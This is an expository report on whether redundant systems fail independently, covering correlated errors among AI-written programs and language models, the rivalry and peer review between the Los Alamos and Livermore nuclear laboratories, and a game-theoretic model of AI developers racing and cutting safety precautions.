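Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had been inaccurate. The original conclusion was fairly modest. They had tested one small program, and they thought a system with more versions might still reach the reliability it needed, but they advised against using the method where failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence.

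Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programmers who never meet might make the same mistakes. They considered a large population of programmers and defined θ(*x*) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input *x*. If an agency picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

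P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Their failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which makes the variance zero. Otherwise the programs fail together more often, because some inputs are hard for all of them.

In an invented example, 90 percent of the brigade's images are easy and 10 percent are hard, perhaps because of dust. Within each group, the programs fail independently.

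| Images | One program fails | Both of two fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90%) | 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| Hard (10%) | 55% | 30.25% | 57.5% |
| All | 10% | 3.25% | 6.4% |

If all images were equally hard, two programs would both fail on 1 percent of them, and a majority of three would fail on 2.8 percent. On the hard images, where each program is usually wrong, a majority vote is wrong slightly more often than a single program.

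### AI agents repeat the experiment

The cost of having several teams write the same program has always limited N-version programming. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code with little human help, make extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave such agents Knight and Leveson's original specification. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Twelve attempts did not produce the required program, five programs crashed and four gave wrong answers on the 200 acceptance tests, which left 48 programs.

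On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. In 81 of the 146 pairs of versions that were written in different languages and each failed at least once, both versions failed on exactly the same cases. Versions from different agent systems often failed on the same cases too.

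Much of the overlap came from a geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, but a circle whose diameter is the distance between the outer two contains all three. In two other conditions, the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and some of the Gemini models' programs used a different method from the reference program. Knight and Leveson had not attributed any of the common faults they found to their specification.

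Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. About 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single versions.

One bad program explains much of this improvement. It failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 versions combined, and without it the single versions would have averaged about 173 failures. Outvoting it is still useful, because it passed the same acceptance tests as the rest and a buyer who wanted only one program could have ended up with it. (A program that fails 1 percent of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 tests.) Voting helped much less with the circle mistake. Almost a third of the groups still failed, probably mostly because two of their three members made it, and the worst groups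 failed on 419 cases.

A month later, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader study of simpler tasks, using 224 programming contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Single programs were correct 88 percent of the time on average, groups of three 90 percent and groups of five 91 percent.

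Voting in groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of the gain calculated for independent failures, and groups of five achieved 0.44. On these figures, five independent programs would have been correct roughly 95 percent of the time. The share fell below 0.3 when every program in a group came from the same model. Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. One pair of models reached 0.69 in groups of five, so it matters a great deal which models are combined.

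These numbers depend on which problems the study included. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, and they did not test the largest models. They found that failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. This is a concern for militaries, which most need a second opinion in unusual situations.

Researchers read about 650 faulty programs and found that programs which failed on different tests often contained the same underlying mistake. In one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs relied on the same kind of shortcut. Similarly, an evaluator who sees the Army's and the Air Force's software fail on different images could conclude that the two systems have different faults when both make the same mistake, such as identifying tanks by the desert behind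 them.

### Why redundancy helps even when independence fails

Ron and colleagues reject the assumption that separately built programs fail independently, but they still recommend N-version programming. These positions are compatible because a second program is a useful backup if it sometimes succeeds where the first one fails, which is a much weaker condition than independence. In the shared-cause example, both programs fail together 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if their failures were independent and 10 percent for a single program. The danger is that a planner will assume independence and use the 1 percent figure in the safety assessment.

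The benefit of combining programs also depends on the alternative, because groups usually beat the average single program but often lose to the best one. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, programs from the strongest model were correct 98 percent of the time alone, and no combination did better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but majority voting discards a correct answer when only a minority of models give it.

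If the Department can reliably identify the best target-recognition program, improving that program may do more good than adding weaker ones. If the Department cannot, a vote among several programs offers some protection against having picked a bad one.

### Errors of judgment

Experiments in which AI models answer questions may be a better guide to target recognition than experiments with code. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a tank looks like, whereas a coding problem such as whether a circle contains three points has an exact answer.

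The largest study is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four choices each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten choices, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

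A cross-check between two systems misses an error when both give the same wrong answer. If two programs both label a school bus as a tank, comparing their answers gives the brigade no warning, whereas it would if one had labeled the bus as a boulder. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a second good model adds less protection against errors than its accuracy suggests. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. A military that buys from two suppliers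 may therefore get much the same model from both.

The evidence on suppliers is mixed, however. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities and found that models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than other models did. Errors had a correlation of 0.59 across different models, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

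By a standard formula, *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* to show that ten copies of a small model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families to about 2.2. Preference training, in which developers tune a model toward answers that people like, contributed to the correlation, raising it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model.

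In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Spiro found a similar pattern in larger commercial models. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

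All three models are now old. The figure may also overstate their similarity, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, if an intelligence officer had consulted three such models and they had agreed, their agreement would have been much weaker confirmation than it seemed.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all got the same question wrong about 3 percent of the time, far more often than the average correlation between pairs implied. The gap remained when the group had only one model per provider.

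Similar errors also make it less reliable to use one AI model to grade another, a cheap way to test software when there are no human labels. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate ones. Kim and colleagues report that concurrent work by Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that judges favor models similar to themselves and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If the Air Force used an AI judge to check the Army's target recognition, it would first need to test the judge against human labels.

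### Is it the models or the questions?

All these measurements compare agreement with some baseline, and Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline largely determines the result. Two students may both fail the hardest question in an exam because it is hard, without having copied from each other or had the same teacher. (Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues.)

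Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two leaderboards. Kim and colleagues' baseline assumes that a model that answers a question wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong answers. When Jo and colleagues instead allowed some questions and answers to be harder than others, much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models did not seem correlated, because any question that all of them missed counted as hard. As they added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly, OpenAI's models began to look correlated. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

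The objection is sound, but it does not make a second system any safer. In the example of easy and hard images, the programs fail independently at any given level of difficulty, yet they still fail together on 3.25 percent of images. Eckhardt and Lee had used varying difficulty to explain why programs fail together. The people in the school bus are in the same danger whether both systems fail because of dust or because of shared training data.

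The baseline matters more when the Department decides what to buy. If dust makes a scene hard for every program that uses an ordinary camera, a program from another supplier will probably fail too, and the Department should consider radar. If both programs fail because they were trained on the same photographs, retraining on new ones may be enough. Jo and colleagues show that it is often impossible to tell which explanation is right from data on agreement between models.

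### What would make two military programs different

These experiments used short programs, exam questions and forecasts rather than military target recognition, so their exact figures should not go into a calculation about weapons. Military programs might have less in common than commercial language models because the services use different sensors over different terrain, or more in common because images of enemy vehicles are scarce and several programs may train on the same ones.

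Testing two programs on a million random cases shows how often they fail together when nobody is trying to make them fail. In war, an enemy who finds a paint scheme that fools both programs will use it on its tanks, so the programs may fail together more often than they did in the tests.

The experiments show that separate management is poor evidence of independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, argues that independence is a property of a pair of systems and that an organization chart cannot show whether two systems have it. The paper lists six things that two AI systems may share, and the list can be adapted to the Army's and the Air Force's target recognition systems.

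| What the programs may share | Example | What would make them more different |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Both learn from the same collection of tank images | Images that each service collects and labels separately |
| Model ancestry | Both adapt the same commercial model | Different base models, with their origins disclosed |
| Training methods and supplier | One contractor trains and tests both | Different contractors and different tests |
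| Tools and settings | Both use the same software to prepare images | Separate software for preparing images |
| Method of checking | Both rely on learned patterns | A check of another kind, such as a map of protected sites |
| Requirement | Both treat any truck with a mounted gun as hostile | An outside review of the definition |

Changing suppliers addresses only part of this list. The requirement is probably the hardest to vary, because cross-checking needs common labels and civilian leaders generally want one policy for all the services. If that policy treats a police truck as hostile, two programs that follow it correctly will both mark the truck as hostile, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

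Two programs deliberately built to differ can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Ghanem credits this result to Littlewood and Miller, who extended Eckhardt and Lee's model in 1989 to programs built by different methods. Suppose half the brigade's images are taken by day and half at night. A program that uses an ordinary camera misses 2 percent of tanks by day and 18 percent at night. One that uses a heat sensor misses 18 percent by day, when the ground is hot, and 2 percent at night. Each misses 10 percent overall, but both miss the same tank only 0.36 percent of the time (0.02 × 0.18), compared with 1 percent if their failures were independent. Someone has to choose the second program for its different weaknesses to get this benefit, and two services that each buy what suits them have no particular reason to do that.

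Comparing models' writing may be an easy way to find pairs that are less likely to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns common to their writing. The most different pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The relationship was moderate. The Department would need another measure for target-recognition systems, which do not produce text.

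The direct way to test for independence is to run both systems on the same labeled images and count the failures they share. If each system misses 100 of 1,000 tanks and their failures are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same tanks. If they both miss 33, they fail together 3.3 times as often as independent systems would. This calculation is easy once one evaluator has both systems and the images. But because the Army and the Air Force test separately, each could test its own system well without learning how often the two fail together.

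Testing also cannot establish that two programs fail independently when failures are very rare. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, makes this argument about systems on which lives depend. If two programs each failed once in 30,000 cases, and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 900 million. An evaluator would need billions of test cases to confirm that figure, and no service has billions of labeled images of tanks and buses. If wrongful attacks must be this rare, the Department could not rely on agreement between two programs alone and would also need to limit where and when a weapon may fire.

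## Whether rival designers catch each other's errors: the two US nuclear weapons laboratories

The same difficulty is more extreme for nuclear warheads. The United States usually carried out fewer than ten nuclear tests of a warhead type during its development and service, according to Miller, Brown and Alonso's *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (1987). That is far too few to measure how often the warhead would fail, so officials had to trust the designers' judgment. Since 1952 they have been able to consult two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, each able to design a complete nuclear explosive. The laboratories had the same mission and competed for the same work, which probably makes them the closest historical test of whether parallel military programs catch each other's errors.

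### A second laboratory

Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and had no American competitor until 1952. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller wanted to develop a hydrogen bomb immediately and came to think that Los Alamos was not trying hard enough. Teller and a fellow physicist, Ernest Lawrence, persuaded Congress to create a second laboratory, according to an article in Washington Monthly. Scientists at Los Alamos considered the newcomers radical and possibly dangerous, and the newcomers considered Los Alamos stodgy.

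A second laboratory also promised some protection against mistakes. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study ordered by Congress, described Livermore as partly a way to reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots. (The NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that now oversees the laboratories.) The government told Livermore to work on designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos. Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, and *A Brief History of Early LLNL Attempts of Small Weapons Program* (Germain, 1991) described the mood before the 1955 tests as "do or die." Those tests succeeded. Shortly before the first of them, Livermore had learned of Los Alamos experiments on how plutonium behaves under pressure, so the rivals were already learning from each other's data.

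The laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. In each one, both laboratories proposed a warhead for the same military requirement, and the winner usually went on to develop its design. A third laboratory, Sandia, made the non-nuclear parts, such as the arming and firing system, and had a separate branch for each rival. But both branches relied on the same groups in Albuquerque for components such as radars, so a fault in one of those components could have affected both laboratories' warheads.

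In the MIT doctoral thesis *Warhead politics* (1995), Sybil Francis asked why two laboratories with essentially identical missions adopted such different strategies. *Warhead politics* attributes the laboratories' behavior to the military's demand for warheads, congressional support for competition, an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, and Livermore's position as the "second lab." Harvey Sapolsky, who supervised the thesis, later argued for competition between the armed services.

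The rule against duplication probably mattered a great deal for safety. Congress would have had little reason to keep funding Livermore if it had offered the same designs as Los Alamos, so Livermore had an incentive to try something different and often more ambitious. Different designs are less likely to contain the same mistake. But the rule also meant that neither laboratory would normally build its own version of the other's warhead, which would have been the most direct way to check it. The competitions produced rival prototypes, and after the military had chosen one, the losing laboratory was not routinely responsible for looking for faults in the winning design.

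### The Polaris warhead

Livermore's W47 was the warhead for Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. The warhead had to be small and light but very powerful, and such warheads depended on technology only a few years old.

In such a warhead, chemical explosive surrounds the nuclear material and compresses it to start the nuclear explosion. The explosive normally goes off in a controlled way, but a crash or fire might set it off at a single point. Designers call a warhead one-point safe if a detonation of this kind would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. A 1968 rule allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance that such a detonation would produce a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

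Livermore had not made the W47 one-point safe when a moratorium on nuclear testing began in 1958. It could not test a safer design, so it added a mechanical safety device. Such a device can be as simple as a neutron-absorbing wire that sits inside the hollow plutonium core until a mechanism pulls it out shortly before the warhead reaches its target. Other warheads already used similar devices successfully, and the W47's designers were confident in theirs.

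Corrosion eventually jammed the mechanical device. In many of the warheads sampled, it failed to finish arming. Miller and colleagues did not give a percentage in their unclassified account, but wrote that "a large fraction" of all W47 warheads would have been duds and that the number was growing as they aged. Livermore found no practical way to repair the device, so it replaced the warhead's first stage with one that was one-point safe without a mechanical device. It needed a nuclear test to certify the new design.

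The device guarded against an accidental nuclear explosion, but it also left many warheads unable to detonate. A submarine's many missiles provided little backup because their warheads all contained the same corroding mechanism.

Rivalry may have contributed to the fault by encouraging Livermore to attempt such a compact warhead. But the direct reason for the device was the moratorium, and several Los Alamos weapons of the period also had trouble with one-point safety. The evidence of the fault came from sampling the warheads, not from rivalry between the laboratories. Miller and colleagues described many other faults in both laboratories' weapons, most of which were found in a similar way or in a nuclear test.

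| Weapon | Laboratory | Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| W47 | Livermore | Corrosion jammed the safety device | Sampling of warheads |
| W68 | Livermore | The explosive decomposed and damaged the detonators | Routine inspection |
| W45 | Livermore | An aged warhead gave half its expected yield | Nuclear test |
| B43 | Los Alamos | An aged bomb gave half its expected yield | Nuclear test |
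| W52 | Los Alamos | After a change of explosive, the warhead gave a fraction of its expected yield | Nuclear test |
| W80 | Los Alamos | The first stage gave a small fraction of its expected yield when cold | Nuclear test |

About a third of the designs that entered service after 1958 needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of these cases nuclear testing had revealed the problem. The authors were Livermore managers who wanted testing to continue, so they had a motive to credit the tests. (Members of Congress had asked another Livermore physicist, Ray Kidder, for a study. The laboratory's director agreed, but also had Miller prepare a separate report.) Still, that motive does not easily explain some of the cases. Los Alamos changed the W52's explosive after accidents with the original one killed six people. Its scientists were so confident in the new design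 that they did not test it as soon as the moratorium ended, and the warhead entered service with a yield too low to be militarily acceptable.

The W45 and the B43 provide the most direct evidence on whether the laboratories' errors were independent. A radioactive component decayed in both weapons. Scientists could calculate the rate of decay fairly easily, but both laboratories underestimated how much the decay would affect the explosion. Los Alamos had to reconsider at least five other weapons for the same reason. The two laboratories made the same mistake despite their different cultures and designs, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory of software errors would predict for a problem that is hard for everyone.

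The laboratories sometimes reviewed each other's work before 1992, especially after a failed test. In the best-known case, Livermore had developed and begun testing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and Los Alamos showed that the idea was infeasible. The error was in a proposal, and finding it required physics that Los Alamos knew as well as Livermore did. But corrosion in a warhead already aboard a submarine was much less visible to the other laboratory.

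### The W88 and its rocket motor

Los Alamos designed the W88 for Trident II, a later submarine missile. Two choices made in 1983 became controversial. The warhead used conventional high explosive, which is likely to detonate in a violent fire or crash, instead of a less sensitive explosive. The warheads also sat close to the missile's third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant could also detonate. An accident with the motor could set off the explosive in the warheads and scatter plutonium, or in the worst case cause a nuclear explosion.

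Both choices had military advantages. Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it must be bigger and heavier. According to the National Academies committee, the W88 competition particularly emphasized making the warhead smaller while reliably reaching the desired yield.

According to Washington Monthly, Livermore scientists reviewed the W88 around the end of the Cold War, concluded that it was unsafe and advised against building it. Los Alamos took this as an insult. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1991) recounts that the directors of the design laboratories raised concerns about several weapons at a congressional hearing in February 1990. Congress then asked a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell to investigate.

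*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the Drell panel's report, published by the House Armed Services Committee, called for an immediate policy review of whether to keep building the W88 warhead or redesign the missile for safety, though it did not declare the W88 unsafe. The panel wanted the question reopened because experts had become less sure how likely a handling accident was to scatter plutonium, the Cold War was ending, and a plutonium plant's shutdown had already interrupted production. Newer computers could also simulate accidents in three dimensions, which showed that earlier two-dimensional simulations had sometimes been misleading and that, for some warheads, an accidental nuclear explosion was more likely than experts had believed.

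Kidder, who worked at Livermore, graded American warheads from A to D by their safety features and gave the W88, a Los Alamos design, a C. The grades do not look partisan, since Livermore's old W68 got a D, though one proposed remedy was to arm Trident II with a smaller number of Livermore's W87s. Kidder also noted that the same concern applied to the older W76, another Los Alamos warhead, which the Navy had already deployed in far larger numbers. The Drell panel had largely overlooked this.

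Washington Monthly wrote that Livermore's judgment of the W88 was wrong "as it turned out," but offered no evidence. Later judgments of the arsenal support that view better. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a campaign group's assessment from the 1990s, concluded that most of the Drell panel's concerns had been resolved and that weapons in the planned arsenal were fully protected against accidental nuclear explosions. Some risk of scattering plutonium would always remain, but the group thought efforts to build "safer" warheads would probably do more harm than good. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) described a workshop whose participants, including current and former weapons scientists, were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads.

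Part of the disagreement comes from the word "unsafe." Livermore was right about the hazard, since the W88 lacked insensitive explosive and sat beside a detonable motor. But reasonable experts could judge differently whether that risk justified a heavier warhead. A record without accidents would not settle the question, because a design with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident each year would still have about a 97 percent chance of going 30 years without one.

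The criticism did some good even if the W88 never needed replacing. On the Drell panel's recommendation, the Navy began attaching warheads only after the missile was in its submarine tube. This was much cheaper than building a new warhead, and it meant that a propellant explosion while the missile was being loaded could no longer set off the warheads.

The Navy and both laboratories could have known in 1983 which explosive and propellant the system used, so rivalry did not uncover a hidden fault. It probably did help to reopen a decision that the customer and the winning designers had little reason to revisit, though the directors of both laboratories had raised safety issues in Congress. Rivalry may also have contributed to the original choice, because the competition rewarded small warheads. But the military set the terms of the competition, and a single laboratory with the same instructions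 might well have made the same choice.

### When the nuclear tests stopped

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which removed the check that had found most of the faults on Miller's list. Reviews between the laboratories became more formal and more frequent. By 2014 each of the three laboratories took part in roughly 800 weapons-related reviews a year, about half of them internal, according to the National Academies committee.

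The most thorough early attempt was a "dual revalidation" of the W76 warhead, which began in 1996. One team from Los Alamos and Sandia and another from Livermore and Sandia independently studied its design, test history and inspection records. This was close to a true cross-check, but it took years, and the laboratories replaced it with smaller reviews they found less cumbersome.

Under a lighter version that began in 2008, the director of each laboratory gets a second opinion on its warheads from a team at the other one, which uses its own computer models. Rivalry had led the laboratories to develop different methods. If their models agree despite different assumptions, the directors have more reason to trust the result, and if they disagree, the teams try to find out why. The reviewers report directly to the director who asked for the review, and no funding depends on the outcome. Laboratory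 directors told the National Academies committee that the reviews worked because they had no winner or loser.

Federal law gives this advice a route to elected leaders. Shalles (2020), in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, explains how it works at Los Alamos:

- Four Livermore teams assess the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads, and brief the Los Alamos director in August.
- A "red team" with experts from all three laboratories challenges Los Alamos's own assessments.
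- By the end of September, the director sends a letter to the secretaries of energy and defense and the chair of the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of their departments. The letter must summarize what the Livermore teams and the red team found.
- The secretaries send the letter to the president by February 1, and the president sends it to Congress by March 15.

A Los Alamos director could still reject Livermore's advice, but could not easily keep Congress from learning about it. Livermore does not deliver its written reports until December, so the September letter has to be based on earlier drafts and briefings.

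Sandia can test its non-nuclear parts, but no other American laboratory has the same range of expertise to review them. Sandia therefore created an internal safety and reliability group that reports to its director and is separate from the design teams. The group's members all come from Sandia, which limits their independence. In one case, Sandia's reviewers missed a mathematical error in a safety signal, part of the system that arms and fires a warhead. A reviewer from Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found the error, and the Air Force made changes.

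Sandia's best-known safety system shows how designers can build independent safeguards into a weapon. In an accident, two switches called strong links keep stray electricity away from the detonators. One closes only after an operator enters a code, and the other only after it senses motion like that of a real flight. (Locks against unauthorized use are a separate subject.) The Drell panel reported that each link should fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the chance that both links fail should be less than one in a million. If one in a hundred of each link's failures had a cause that defeated both links, that chance would rise to about 11 in a million.

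Fire could make the strong links fail together, so Sandia added a "weak link," a part that the warhead needs to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. A fire should therefore disable the warhead before the strong links fail. If two AI programs both fail in dust, a sensor could provide similar protection by stopping the weapon from firing when it detects too much dust.

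### The National Academies' verdict

The National Academies committee concluded that peer review at the laboratories was mostly healthy. It found few cases in which a review had forced a major change, and no clear case in which reviewers had missed a problem. The lack of known misses is weak evidence that reviewers catch errors, because without nuclear tests a shared mistake about how the nuclear explosion works might never be detected. The committee also relied on the laboratories to choose many of the speakers and topics, and its members had various connections to the laboratories.

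The committee thought much of the benefit of review came before the reviewers arrived. Designers who knew that experts would question them recalculated their results and often found their own mistakes. This is roughly the opposite of social shirking. It works even if the reviewers share the designers' blind spots, but it depends on the designers expecting hard questions.

The committee also found that reviewers who were too close to a technology could miss its subtle flaws, and that Sandia used outside experts less than its own written guidance required. It found that Los Alamos and Livermore lacked written guidance for many reviews, including when to hold them and what to do about the findings. Some observers worried that these two laboratories were becoming too similar as staff moved between them and the government encouraged them to share computer codes. The similarity might make reviews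 easier to organize, but it might also make agreement between the laboratories less meaningful.

Design competition was in worse condition. The laboratories had not held a full competition, one that led to a prototype, since 1992. In the largest design study, for a "Reliable Replacement Warhead," each team criticized the other's design at a large meeting in front of officials from the Energy and Defense departments. Both designs improved, but the meeting caused resentment between the laboratories and mistrust of the NNSA that remained in 2015. The committee thought the teams should have had a chance to answer technical criticism before the officials heard it.

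According to Hafemeister's *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough*, the NNSA chose Livermore's design in 2007 over a more creative one from Los Alamos. Livermore's design was more cautious and drew on earlier nuclear tests. In the 1950s, Livermore had been the more creative of the two laboratories. Their roles may have reversed because officials now wanted a warhead they could trust without a nuclear test. Congress canceled the program before anyone built a prototype.

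The National Academies committee recommended that the two laboratories keep independent design teams with different methods. It also recommended that the NNSA hold a series of competitions in which designers build prototypes and test them without a nuclear explosion. The prototypes would never enter the arsenal, but Physics Today pointed out that such a program might still raise fears of a new weapon, as the Reliable Replacement Warhead had.

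### Do military AI programs meet the same conditions?

The laboratories' checks worked best when the reviewers had the same data as the designers, were equally expert and served the same customer, and when someone had to respond to their findings. Current military AI programs only partly meet these conditions.

Los Alamos and Livermore shared the results of failed tests, and each laboratory's reviewers can apply their own models to the other's warheads. The Army and the Air Force have no comparable routine for target-recognition software. Sharing data should be the easiest condition to meet because labeled images are cheap to copy, although secrecy and suppliers' rights could hinder it. The services would do better to share test images and results than training data and models, so that their programs stay different.

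Equal expertise is harder to arrange. The National Academies committee defined a peer reviewer as someone who could have done the work under review. Livermore's designers could have designed the W88, but an Air Force office that licenses a commercial AI model usually could not have built that model or the Army's. Its staff can still find errors by testing, and may know more about tanks than the supplier. But the peers who could review the model for internal faults are likely to work for a competing supplier, which may have neither access to the model nor a reason to help.

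The Department is nominally the services' common customer, but each service mostly writes its own requirements and buys for itself. The combatant commands are closer to being a common customer, since they use Maven and depend on what several services supply. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could also become one for drones, which would make it easier to compare two programs on the same task. But judging by the W88, both competitors will probably neglect the same safety feature if the customer mainly rewards speed or low cost.

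The duty to respond was the condition that took longest to meet for nuclear weapons. An earlier review found that the government began modifying weapons only in 1984, although experts knew in 1973 how to make them safer. From 1974, experts warned repeatedly about a missile that bombers carried on alert, because a fire on the aircraft might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Air Force took it off alert only in 1990, after the public learned of the concern. The Drell panel wanted reviewers to have direct access to the two secretaries, and wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said a weapon was safe. Even after 1992, the Air Force and Navy sometimes declined to make changes reviewers recommended, perhaps because of cost.

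The leaders of the Department's seven main AI projects report their progress every month, but these reports do not require them to answer criticism from another service. If an Air Force tester found that the Army's software marked school buses as armored vehicles, the Army could simply disagree. A rule like the one for warheads would put the tester's finding and the Army's reply in a report to the secretary and Congress. The Army could still reject the finding, but civilians would know if it did.

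Such a report would have to be issued more than once a year. A warhead changes slowly, so an annual assessment usually describes the weapon still in service. But if the Army updated its software every week, an annual review would examine one version in 52. A second service could rerun a shared set of test images on every update and save its experts' time for versions whose results had changed. Rerunning the images would cost much less than a nuclear test, and in this respect AI programs could check each other better than the laboratories ever could.

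## Whether competition between suppliers lowers safety terms

Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design warheads, but neither could tell the government how to use them. Companies that sell AI models, however, often set conditions on use. For example, a contract might forbid the military from letting a model choose targets without a person involved. A supplier with strict conditions may lose business to one with looser conditions, and critics fear that all suppliers will then loosen theirs. This fear resembles an older argument about AI developers who skip precautions to finish first.

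### The racing argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts that older argument into a simple model in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

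A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and a win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

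*s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if µ/(*en*) is 1 or more.

With µ = 2 and full enmity, two teams both choose full safety, but five teams each choose *s* = 0.4, so the winner causes a disaster 60 percent of the time. Each of the five still wins a fifth of the time, but its expected payoff is 0.08, down from 0.2 if all five chose full safety. But a team that took more care on its own would only make a rival's win more likely.

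The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk here, and so does more information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to cut corners on safety.

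Extra teams can make the race safer, contrary to the general rule, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

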